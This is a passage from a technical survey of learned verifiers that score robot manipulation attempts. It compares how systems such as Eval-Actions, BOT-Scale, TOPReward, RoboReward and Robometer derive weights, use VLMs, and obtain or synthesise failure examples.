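Leng and colleagues estimate that FLORA costs \$0.72 per hour of video, compared with \$88.49 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. Both figures cover dividing video into actions and captioning them, but not scoring quality. FLORA's figure comes from a model of computing costs at an assumed \$10 per processor-hour, with a range from \$0.51 to \$1.26. NVIDIA used 512 processors to label up to 200,000 hours of video a day, which at the same assumed price is about \$0.61 per hour of video, roughly consistent with the estimate. At that speed, the human footage behind GR00T 2 would take about two days to label.

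### Where the weights come from

Somebody has to decide that spilling costs 0.2 and not 0.3. *Eval-Actions* and BOT-Scale take their weights from data instead.

For Eval-Actions, ten experts graded more than 6,000 recordings from 1 to 10, considering completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The experts agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between one expert's grades and those of the other nine, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

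Experts also ranked small batches of attempts. A search algorithm then adjusted the weights of measured smoothness and time, along with the penalties for collisions and failure, until the resulting order matched the experts' rankings as closely as possible. On recordings not used in that search, the scores had the following rank correlations with the experts' grades:

| Score | Rank correlation |
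|---|---|
| Success or failure alone | 0.53 |
| Physical measurements with weights set by hand | 0.78 |
| The same measurements with weights tuned to expert rankings | 0.90 |

Tuning the weights closed most of the gap between the hand-made score and the agreement among experts. But 37.4% of the recordings were failures, so every correlation partly reflects agreement on which recordings failed.

Eval-Actions also includes AutoEval, a model that predicts these scores. Its rank correlation with the tuned score was 0.54 when given only a summary of the robot's joint movements, 0.81 with video alone and 0.84 with both. For these criteria at least, most of the evidence was in the video.

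*BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from medicine, where clinicians assess coma or surgical skill with lists of observable behaviours. The researchers defined twelve kinds of robot error and kept the seven that their detector could recognise often enough to set a penalty. These include awkward grasps, misplaced objects and collisions. Each attempt starts with 100 points and loses some for each kind of error.

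The penalties come from 4,000 other simulated attempts. If $a$ is the share of attempts with a given error that ended in failure, and $s$ is that error's weight, the deductions are

$$\text{after a failure: } \frac{s}{a(2-a)} \qquad\qquad \text{after a success: } \frac{s}{2-a}$$

The seven weights sum to 100 and are proportional to $a$, so errors that often accompany failure lower the score more. With $a = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, an error lowers the score by 13.3 points if the attempt failed and 6.7 if the robot recovered. A failed attempt with none of the seven errors recorded loses about 83 points.

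Eight people rated 800 simulated videos of ten tasks from 1 to 5. BOT-Scale's average rank correlation with their ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.45 to 0.68 for three other evaluators. Among the 505 successes, its correlation was 0.59, and none of the others exceeded 0.22. The comparison favoured BOT-Scale, because its detector had trained on 1,916 clips labelled with the errors it detects and the other evaluators hadn't. Still, the low correlations among successes suggest that much of the agreement reported for such evaluators comes from telling failures from successes.

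The exact weights mattered less in BOT-Scale than in Eval-Actions. Giving all seven errors equal weight changed the average from 0.79 to 0.80, though it lowered agreement on other measures. Applying the same penalty after success and failure reduced the average to 0.74. The weights may matter less because BOT-Scale only tallies which errors occurred, whereas scores in Eval-Actions depend on how much an extra second counts against a jerky movement.

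### Written reasons from people and models

A score of 0.6 might mean the robot spilled something, grasped badly or left a cup in the air. RoboArena's evaluators write down why they prefer an attempt, and FLORA's annotators describe each visible mistake. These notes help engineers decide what to fix, even if no model is trained on them.

Some models produce their own explanations. AHA and RoboFAC analyse failures in robot manipulation, and Wan and colleagues classify both as trained verifiers for detecting failure. Guardian checks a robot's plan as well as its actions for mistakes. These systems must both detect failures and explain them, and a system that detects failures well may still explain them poorly.

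Other models write out their reasoning before they give a score. Listing what moved, what didn't and what remains to be done is meant to make the score more accurate.

### Does writing a reason first improve the score?

Results from Eval-Actions suggest that adding a written explanation can make scores worse. Eval-Actions trained four VLMs to predict scores with and without a written explanation. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted scores and the reference scores.

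| Model | Expert grade alone | Tuned physical score alone | Score with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, 2.2 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

All four models did worse when they also had to write reasons. Qwen3-VL's accuracy at recognising success also fell, from about 90% to 81%. The training targets differed in other ways too, so the written reasons may not explain the whole drop, and larger models might handle the extra task better.

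One likely cause is that the score makes up only a tiny part of the training text. If an explanation has 100 words and the score is one number, ordinary training mostly teaches the model to match the wording. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards accurate scores. A similar stage in Eval-Actions raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70.

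SOLE-R1 is a model with 8 billion parameters that estimates progress at each moment of a robot's attempt. It first describes what changed, whether the change helped and what should happen next. The team trained it on 1.2 million such explanations from 41,000 videos, along with more general reasoning data. The explanations came from progress values that were already known:

1. In simulation, a formula calculated progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and its goal. Templates turned changes in those distances into sentences, such as one stating that the gripper had moved closer, and another model varied the wording.
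2. In real videos, progress came from the clock, as in the $t/T$ label. A VLM received the frames and the progress value, then wrote an explanation to fit.
3. To provide examples of lost progress, the team played parts of the real videos backwards.

Explanations written this way can repeat errors from the time-based label. The label keeps rising during a spill, so the VLM has to explain why the attempt advanced, and it may leave out the spill or even describe it as progress.

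Despite this weakness, robots that started with random behaviour and used only SOLE-R1's scores as rewards learned 24 of 40 tasks that were new to the model. They learned fewer than ten with each of the other scoring models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't show how much the written reasons contribute, because SOLE-R1 also trained on many examples of imperfect behaviour.

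Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic*, present PRIMO-R1, which also reasons before estimating progress from 0 to 100. During reinforcement learning, it earns points for the right format and for accuracy:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{100}\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimate and $y$ is the reference value. An estimate of 60 when the reference is 75 receives 0.85, regardless of the explanation that precedes it.

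PRIMO-R1's average error was 15.5 points, compared with 30.0 for the model it started from and 20.7 for GPT-4o. Video-R1 and Cosmos-Reasoning, two models of the same size trained on other kinds of video reasoning, had average errors of about 29. So training on robot progress seems to matter a lot, and the ability to write out reasoning doesn't seem to be enough on its own. On a real humanoid robot that wasn't in the training data, PRIMO-R1's error rose to 21.4, while a rival, ProgressLM, had an error of 15.8 with its own recommended inputs.

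*ProcVLM* (2026) estimates progress by reasoning about which steps of the procedure remain. In the nuts example, treating lifting, pouring and setting down the cup as separate steps would help, because a pause would not complete any of them. But the estimates can be less accurate if the training data divides the task badly or marks the boundary between two steps at the wrong moment.

### The right score with the wrong reason

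An explanation can give the wrong cause even when the score is right. Suppose a model gives attempt C a score of 0.2 because the last frame shows an empty plate, and outputs the explanation that the robot missed the cup. In fact, the robot grasped the cup but tilted it too little. The score is still fine for ranking attempts, but an engineer who believed the explanation would collect more examples of grasping, which wouldn't correct the tilt.

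The accuracy reward in PRIMO-R1 can't detect this, because it depends only on the number. SOLE-R1's second stage of training has the same limitation. PRIMO-R1 recognised failures with 67.0% accuracy on a benchmark called RoboFail, but a verdict counted as correct whether or not the model found the right cause.

A model can also describe an event correctly but give it the wrong grade. Leng and colleagues describe a toy-assembly recording in which GPT-6 Astra wrote that a wing had fallen onto the table, which was correct, but labelled the moment suboptimal instead of a failure. The model had recognised the event, so the mistake was in grading it.

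To test a model's explanations of failures, researchers need failed attempts whose causes they know. They can create these in a simulator by shifting the gripper or reducing the tilt of a pour, then check whether the model names the fault they introduced. If 70 of 100 failed pours come from too little tilt and 30 from missed grasps, a model that always answers "too little tilt" will be right 70% of the time without diagnosing anything. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each cause.

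Another test is to keep the video fixed and change the explanation before the model gives its score, for example from "the robot tilted the cup too little" to "the robot missed the cup". If the score never changes under such edits, it probably doesn't depend on the explanation. If it does change, a wrong explanation can make the score wrong.

Xue and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating the score directly from the recorded errors, so the explanation always matches the score. The records can still be wrong, as in a check of 18 successful attempts with none of the seven errors, where the detector wrongly found errors in three. When errors occur together, it can also be unclear which one caused the failure. All 40 attempts in which the robot appeared to do something other than its instruction also had a recorded collision. The total penalty can then match people's ratings even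 if only one of those two errors caused the failure.

For an engineer, the most useful test of an explanation is whether fixing the cause it names helps. If attempt C is said to have failed because of too little tilt, the robot can repeat it with the same grasp and more tilt. The nuts should come out if the explanation is correct.

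## How is a learned verifier built?

Learned verifiers score most robot attempts because nobody can repeat thousands of them to find out what went wrong in each. The meaning of a score depends on the verifier's inputs, the pretrained network it starts from, the label on each recording and the training loss.

### From video frames to a score

A verifier's simplest input is a single frame plus the instruction, which is fast but leaves out what happened earlier, some of which a sequence of frames can show. A verifier that monitors a running robot can use only the frames so far, while one that grades recordings can also use what happened afterwards. The goal is usually a sentence, but it can be a picture of the finished task, as in VIP. Zhang and colleagues note that a picture shows details that a sentence leaves out, though it can mislead if the camera or the plate is different. Some verifiers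 also use several camera views.

Most recent verifiers start from a VLM, which converts frames and words into lists of numbers and combines them over many layers. Developers commonly get a score from the VLM by having it write the score as text, by using the probability it assigns to a particular word, or by adding a small network, called a head, that computes a score from the VLM's internal numbers.

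Liang and colleagues sort the 114 methods in their survey into five kinds, by the question that the output answers. The table gives invented values for each kind on attempt D, in which the robot pours cleanly and then knocks the plate off the table.

| Question | Kind of output | After the pour | After the plate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it done? | outcome | yes | no |
| How far along is it? | absolute progress | 1.0 | 0 |
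| Which is better? | relative | better than before the pour | worse than before the fall |
| How much is still to come? | temporal value | 0 seconds left | the robot can't finish |
| Several of these | hybrid | yes, 1.0 | no, 0 |

### Prompting a VLM without training it

The easiest way to get a learned verifier is to use a VLM that someone else has already trained. But if you give the VLM the frames in order and ask for a completion percentage for each, the percentages often rise steadily however badly the robot does, as *ROVER* (2025) explains in its account of earlier work.

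Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), gets around this by shuffling the frames:

1. The prompt gives the task and the first frame, which counts as 0% complete.
2. The other frames follow in random order. The prompt adds that the robot's skill is unknown and that a frame can score below zero if things are worse than at the start.
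3. The VLM writes a percentage for each frame.
4. A program puts the percentages back in time order.

The scores now have to come from what each frame shows. The last frame of attempt C shows a full cup and an empty plate, so a good VLM should score it near zero. But shuffling also removes useful information. For example, a closed drawer looks the same before and after the robot puts a pen in it.

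GVL produced useful estimates for more than 300 real tasks. Its prompt can also include worked examples from other tasks, other robots or videos of people, so egocentric footage could help a verifier without any training.

GVL works only if the VLM can write sensible numbers. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran GVL on successful robot demonstrations and measured how closely the order of the scores matched the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. GVL reached 0.57 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.22 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM.

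TOPReward avoids written numbers. Its prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. A VLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the score can be the log probability of "True":

$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t},\, c)$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to time $t$ and $c$ is the prompt containing the instruction. Repeating the calculation on longer and longer stretches of the video gives a curve. With the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the match with time order rose from 0.22 to 0.87.

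A model that only tracked elapsed time would score 1 on that test, so the paper also checked whether the scores depend on the instruction. For 150 successful videos, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. These correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The instruction does affect the score, but 19% can't be read as the probability of success, because every one of these attempts succeeded. The score is useful mainly for comparing attempts.

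The method draws progress curves by rescaling each attempt's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works for an attempt known to have succeeded, but attempt C would also reach 1 at some point. Chen, Harrison and colleagues therefore use the unscaled probabilities to detect success. They combine the rise in "True" relative to "False" over the attempt with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. On 279 attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time with the smaller Qwen3-VL and 97% with a larger one.

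TOPReward needs no training, but it did use some labels to choose the word "True", whose probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. Prompt format also matters. Through Gemini's interface, which forces a chat format, TOPReward's match with time order was 0.43, below GVL's 0.57.

The scores can also weight training data. The team gave each step of a demonstration the weight

$$w_k = \min\big(e^{0.2\,(r_k - r_{k-1})},\ 2\big)$$

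so a step that raises the log probability by 1 counts 1.22 times and one that lowers it by 1 counts 0.82 times. Across six real tasks with ten trials each, average completion rose from 48% with ordinary imitation to 68%.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and success detection

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a VLM that Google released in July 2026. The model plans a robot's steps, passes the movements to a separate VLA and checks whether each step worked. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a VLA of the same name in November.

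ER 2 detects success and failure from video, including spills, slips and misalignments partway through a task, whereas earlier versions used still images. It placed frames in the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 20% if the levels were equally common. This measure counts all wrong answers the same, whether they were off by one level or four.

ER 2 can also find when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is probably good enough for deciding when to start the next step. But in attempt B the first nuts reach the plate only a second before others land on the table, so an error of that size could put the spill at the wrong point in the pour.

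### RoboReward's grades from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, describe the training of an outcome verifier in enough detail to follow from data to score. It watches a whole attempt and grades the final state:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | no relevant change |
| 2 | a small but insufficient change |
| 3 | good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
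| 4 | one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | every requirement met |

The clean pour would get a 5, and the pour with a small spill perhaps a 4. Attempts C and D would probably both get a 1, because neither ends with nuts on the plate.

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 from each of its datasets and gave them all a 5, on the assumption that demonstrations succeed. They added the RoboArena attempts, converting the evaluators' progress scores to the same five grades. That still left few failures, so they made synthetic negatives:

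1. A VLM describes a successful video in detail.
2. A language model proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, an instruction to put it on the shelf earns partial credit and one to clean the pot earns none.
3. A program also cuts successful videos short at several points and keeps the original instruction.
4. A VLM checks each new example against the grades and rejects those that don't fit.

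For the clean pour, this could produce an instruction to pour the nuts into a bowl, or a video that stops with the cup over the plate, but neither would show nuts on the table.

Lee and colleagues' dataset has 54,135 examples. They report all of them as automatically generated, but the total includes RoboArena attempts that people scored. They used 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for choosing between versions of the model and 2,831 for testing, with different task descriptions in each part. A person checked every test example and discarded those whose grade the video didn't justify. This makes the test more reliable but may make it easier, since debatable cases are the most likely to be discarded.

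The team then trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. The usual loss for this kind of training is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(g \mid \text{video},\ \text{instruction})$$

where $g$ is the right grade. The larger model's average error on the test was 0.67 grades, compared with 0.89 for the same Qwen3-VL before this training and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier Google model. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the grades were equally common. RoboReward had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, though FLORA and GPT-6 Astra have since done better on the same test.

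### Why five grades instead of success or failure?

Lee and colleagues chose grades after an experiment in simulation. They trained three verifiers on the simulator's measurements: one to predict success or failure, one to predict continuous progress, and one to predict progress in five grades. Each verifier then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on three tasks. Policies learned almost as fast with either progress verifier as with the simulator's true success test, but much more slowly with the success-or-failure verifier.

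The binary reward worked well when it was always right, so the problem wasn't the binary reward itself. A likely explanation is that errors in a binary label do more damage. A binary verifier that mistakes a near miss for a success changes a 0 to a 1, while a graded verifier might only change a 4 to a 5. The grades also reward partial progress, which helps when successes are rare. Continuous scores did no better than five grades, and people find grades easier to assign consistently.

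The team then compared sources of reward on a real robot arm. The policy had already learned from demonstrations. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table shows how often the policy succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person marking success | 75% | 90% |
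| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's rewards clearly improved the policy on both tasks. The policy succeeded more often with human rewards, 15 times compared with 10 on the first task and 18 compared with 16 on the second, but these differences could be chance. The person also gave only 0 or 1 while the models gave grades, so the rewards differed in kind as well as in source.

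### Robo-Dopamine's signed steps

Robo-Dopamine, which Tan and colleagues published in 2025, scores the change between two moments. Its network takes in images of the start, the goal and the two moments, usually from several cameras, and outputs a step $H$ between −1 and 1. A positive step is a share of the distance still to go, and a negative one is a share of the progress already made. Starting from progress $p$, this gives

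$$p' = \begin{cases} p + H(1 - p) & \text{if } H \ge 0 \\ p + Hp & \text{if } H < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose progress in attempt B is 0.6 when some nuts spill. A step of −0.2 lowers it to 0.48. When the rest reach the plate, a step of +0.6 raises it to 0.79. When the plate falls in attempt D, a step of −1 takes progress to zero. Progress stays between 0 and 1 however many steps there are.

This form suits reinforcement learning because a setback gets a negative score when it happens. But Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can build up along a chain of comparisons. If the robot does nothing and the verifier wrongly outputs +0.05 ten times in a row, estimated progress rises from 0.5 to 0.70.

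Robo-Dopamine learned from more than 3,400 hours of manipulation data in which people had marked key moments. In its original form, it also needs a goal image and extra training on a demonstration of each new task. This is reasonable in a factory, but less so in a home where tasks keep changing.

### SARM and the value of what comes next

SARM, another 2025 method, is for long tasks. It recognises which stage the robot has reached and estimates progress within that stage. People label the stages in the training recordings. If a task has $K$ stages of equal weight, one simple way to combine the two estimates is

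$$y = \frac{k - 1 + \tau}{K}$$

where $k$ is the current stage and $\tau$ is progress within it, from 0 to 1. With lifting, pouring and putting down as the three stages, the robot is at 0.5 halfway through the pour. A long pause while it puts the cup down doesn't change that label, as it would with $t/T$.

The risk is now that the network will misidentify a stage. If it mistakes pouring for putting down, the score jumps by a third. In attempt C, the robot goes through the motions of all three stages, so stage labels help only if the network learns that the third stage requires nuts on the plate.

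Liang and colleagues group SARM with verifiers that estimate how much is still to come. RynnValue, for example, predicts the seconds left until the robot finishes, so a slow but careful robot gets a worse score than a fast one in the same position. Others predict the future reward under a particular policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(o_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \;\Big|\; o_{1:t}\Big]$$

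Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. RECAP, the training method behind π*0.6, uses this kind of estimate. The value depends on which policy acts next as well as on the video so far. With the cup over the plate, a policy that usually spills has a lower value than one that pours well, even if the two recordings are identical up to that point. A value learned from one policy's attempts may therefore grade another's poorly.

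### How Robometer combines progress, success and preference

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to answer three of these questions. It uses comparisons to learn from failed attempts without asking anyone to score the attempts' progress.

The RBM-1M dataset has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, but not all of them are separate attempts. In one part, 216,911 trajectories come from only 34,098 long recordings, because each short skill within a recording is also counted as a trajectory. Some recordings may also appear from more than one camera. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three quarters of these trajectories are simulated.

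RBM-1M also includes 37,030 clips from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of egocentric cooking videos. The team used these clips only for comparisons because their descriptions and end times were unreliable. In early experiments, training on Epic-Kitchens alone helped predict rewards for robots, but training on EgoDex didn't. The team suggests this may be because Epic-Kitchens has varied, cluttered backgrounds. If so, the range of scenes in egocentric video could matter more for training a verifier than precise hand tracking.

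During training, Robometer takes in an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Using the same number of frames for both keeps it from treating length as a sign of quality. The network is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with three heads, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The progress head predicts the $t/T$ label for each frame of the first video. It does so by spreading probability over ten levels of progress, with the loss

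$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q_{t,i}\,\log \hat{p}_{t,i}$$

Here $\hat{p}_{t,i}$ is the predicted probability of level $i$ and $q_{t,i}$ is the target probability. If $t/T$ lies a quarter of the way from one level to the next, the target puts 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. When the verifier is used, the progress score is the average of the levels, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

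The preference head outputs the probability $P$ that the first video shows the task done better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\big[\,y \log P + (1 - y)\log(1 - P)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first video is the better one and 0 otherwise. Bradley-Terry learning would score each video separately and then compare the scores. Robometer processes both together, which worked much better in the team's tests. The success head predicts whether the task is complete at each frame, with a loss that gives extra weight to the rarer label.

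People didn't choose between the pairs. The team built them from three sources:

- Attempts at the same task with different results, where the success or the higher progress score wins.
- Videos of different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction wins and the other has a progress target of 0.
- A successful video and a copy that runs partly backwards, where the original wins and the copy's progress labels fall during the reversed part.

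Many demonstrations continue after the robot has finished the task, which would distort the time-based labels. For each data source, someone spent about two minutes watching ten recordings and marking when the task was complete. In training, all frames after the typical finishing point counted as showing a completed task.

Training Robometer took about two days on four processors. The training ran for 6,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, or about 416,000 pairs in total, so it can't have used every trajectory in the dataset.

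### What the preferences add

The team trained versions with less data or fewer losses to find out which parts mattered, then tested them on robots and scenes that were mostly new to the model. Kendall's τ in the table measures how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training | Match with time order | Kendall's τ | Average gap between success and failure |
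|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If no scores tie, these τ values mean that about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs were ordered correctly. The match with time order barely changed, so a team relying on it would have missed the improvement.

The second version had no failed attempts to learn from. Its comparisons came from reversed videos and mismatched instructions, which take almost no effort to produce and could also be made from egocentric video. But these comparisons don't show which of two successful pours was neater.

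Robometer and TOPReward each scored higher in their own developers' tests. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who developed Robometer, report that its scores matched time order at 0.94, compared with 0.40 for TOPReward. Chen, Harrison and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, used different videos and report 0.86 for Robometer and 0.94 for TOPReward. Both teams ran TOPReward on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The Robometer team measured how closely the scores rise in a straight line, while the TOPReward team measured only their order. That difference doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because TOPReward also led by 0.92 to 0.86 when its developers tested for a straight-line match with annotated progress. The choice of videos or the prompt format may explain it.

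### Four uses of the same scores

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer for several jobs without training it further:

- Reinforcement learning on a real robot: Robometer supplied the rewards and decided when each attempt was over, so a person only had to reset the scene. Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model it reached 55%.
- Learning from stored recordings: on two tasks with a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations, policies succeeded about 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative reward.
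- Choosing training data: Robometer searched unlabelled recordings for segments relevant to a task, and policies trained on its choices succeeded about 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative search method.
- Detecting failures: on 100 attempts it had an average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.81. RoboReward had 0.74.

In the first experiment, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because it was trained to grade finished attempts but the experiment also used it to score attempts in progress.

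Robometer takes only eight frames as input, always including the first and current ones, so in a long task a brief collision halfway through may fall between frames.

### Pretraining, video order and human labels

These verifiers draw on the same three kinds of information in very different proportions.

| System | Pretraining | Video order | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | almost everything | removed by shuffling | none needed |
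| TOPReward | almost everything | frames arrive in order, but nothing is trained on it | success labels helped to choose the answer word |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| RoboReward | Qwen3-VL, and other models that made and checked labels | shortened videos | RoboArena progress scores, and a check of the test set |
| Robometer | Qwen3-VL | $t/T$ labels and reversed videos | success and failure labels, RoboArena scores, finishing times |
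| Robo-Dopamine | a VLM | steps forwards and backwards between key moments | the key moments |
| SARM | image and text features | time within each stage | the stages |

*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2, mentions only extra datasets for "embodied reasoning", Google's term for reasoning about space, time and physical tasks. Some of that data may well include human judgements of success, but the card doesn't mention any.

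Pretraining appears to be essential. When Robometer replaced the VLM with a network that lacked this pretraining and trained it on the same data, Kendall's τ fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The replacement also had an eighth as many parameters, so size may explain some of the drop.

Training a pretrained VLM on a modest amount of robot data wasn't enough. An ordinary Qwen3-VL trained on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 robot successes and failures, reached a τ of only 0.10. Robometer reached 0.44 on the same test before any training on RoboFAC and 0.80 after it. The ordinary model's scores did follow time order, with a match of 0.73, so it seems to have learned when things happen in a video but not much about which attempts went well.

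The human labels in RoboReward and Robometer mostly record whether an attempt succeeded or how far it got. Almost none cover care, smoothness or damage, so they do little to teach a verifier to distinguish a gentle success from a rough one. FLORA's labels for clumsy actions and the criteria that annotators name in Freeform Preference Learning do include such qualities. Adding labels like these to a few thousand successful attempts might improve a verifier's judgement of execution quality more than adding another million demonstrations that all have the same grade.

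## Does a verifier need to see failed and unsafe behaviour?

Most of the recordings available for training a verifier show a robot or a person succeeding. Developers who want examples of failure can alter successful recordings, stage failures in a simulator or collect real ones. A verifier learns something different from each source, and at least one recent verifier seems to do well without being trained on any failures.

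### Why recordings of failure are scarce

The main reason is that a policy trained by imitation copies its data, so people who build datasets for imitation learning remove the bad examples. For example, *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on robot policies, used 74,604 episodes marked as successes from *DROID*, a widely used collection of recordings of one type of robot arm. *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) released about 107,000 successful recordings and 5,000 failures.

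Wu and colleagues also compared their dataset with 18 earlier ones and marked only four as containing failures. The true number is higher, because the comparison lists DROID as having none, but *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 1,486 failed episodes from it.

Failures also take time to produce. A language model can generate thousands of bad answers in parallel, but a robot has to act out each mistake, and then someone has to reset the scene. *DROID* (2024) lists safety, hardware and labour among the difficulties of collecting any robot data. Tian and colleagues add that teams discard many failures or keep them private.

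### Making failures out of successes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, argue that recording failures would put a great extra burden on demonstrators. Their verifier learns from rewound video instead. A training clip of length $T$ plays forwards to a random frame $i$, then backwards for a random number of frames. The labels rise and then fall:

$$y = \begin{cases} t/T & \text{for frame } t \text{ before the turn} \\ (i - t)/T & \text{for the } t\text{-th frame after the turn} \end{cases}$$

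If a ten-second clip plays forwards for six seconds and then backwards for two, the label rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4. The verifier also learns to give a score of zero to videos that don't match the instruction.

Rewinding a video from the moment a robot grasps a cup produces only a loose likeness of the robot dropping it, although Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest that the two look alike. A dropped cup speeds up as it falls and may tip over or roll away, whereas in a rewound video the hand lowers the cup gently and lets go. Liang and colleagues point out that a real drop unfolds forwards in time. Rewinding a pour makes the nuts fly off the plate and back into the cup, and never shows them scattering on the table. The ReWiND paper acknowledges that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argues that this does no harm because a robot will never encounter those scenes. That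 may be true, but these clips still can't teach a verifier what a spill looks like.

Rewinding still helps a lot. ReWiND's scores were used to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Rewinding probably helps because it trains the network on examples where the score falls, whereas all the labels for a matching instruction would otherwise rise. Demonstrations from the same simulated environment mattered even more, as the correlation was only 0.18 without them.

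RoboReward's developers cut videos short and swapped their instructions. The table shows what each kind of negative might look like for the nuts.

| Negative | Example | What it can teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewound video | nuts fly from the plate into the cup | progress can be lost | how things fall, spill or break |
| Clipped video | the video stops with the cup over the plate | an unfinished task earns partial credit | finishing the movements without the result |
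| Swapped instruction | a clean pour, labelled "put the cup on the shelf" | the score depends on the task | doing the right task badly |
| Simulated failure | a simulated hand drops the cup | what a drop looks like as it happens | errors that nobody programmed |
| Real failure | a robot spills nuts on the table | errors that happen in practice | accidents too rare to have been recorded |

### Staging failures in a simulator

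Fang and colleagues wrote a program that makes a simulated robot fail in chosen ways. It divides picking up and placing an object into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then interferes with the attempt:

- For a collision, it turns off collision avoidance when planning the movement.
- For a missed grasp, it shifts the target so that the gripper closes on air.
- For a drop, it twists the hand at random while the robot carries the object.
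- For jitter, it adds a little noise to the joints at every step.
- For a recovery, it lets the robot collide, then plans a clear path so that the robot can finish.

The program also discards attempts in which the interference didn't work, such as a shifted grasp that caught the object anyway. The label rises until the error and then falls, or rises again if the robot recovers. A jittery success gets a lower score than a smooth one, so the labels partly reflect execution quality. A formula sets the size of the deduction, which may not match how people would judge the movement.

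The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, including 12,481 from this program and others from DROID and two more simulators. The resulting verifier, DenseReward, had an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. The test data came from the same sources as the training data and used the same labelling rules, so this comparison measures how well the verifier recognises familiar kinds of failure.

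On real video from DROID, the error was 0.259. If the correct scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. RoboReward and Robometer had errors of about 0.5 on the same videos, which suggests they use the scale differently. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which verifier judges real attempts best.

Fang and colleagues also used DenseReward to help train a real robot. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on one task and 7 of 10 on another, compared with 6 and 4 when trained by the same method without DenseReward. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the experiment did not include a verifier trained without failures.

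Video models may eventually provide another source of failure examples. *WorldLine* (2026) presents a model that predicts video from a robot's actions. Its training data includes real missed grasps, slips and collisions that the team staged. Such a model could show the result of a bad action without a robot performing it. Someone would still have to judge the videos, because the model's training uses no outcome labels.

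### Failures by people and by policies

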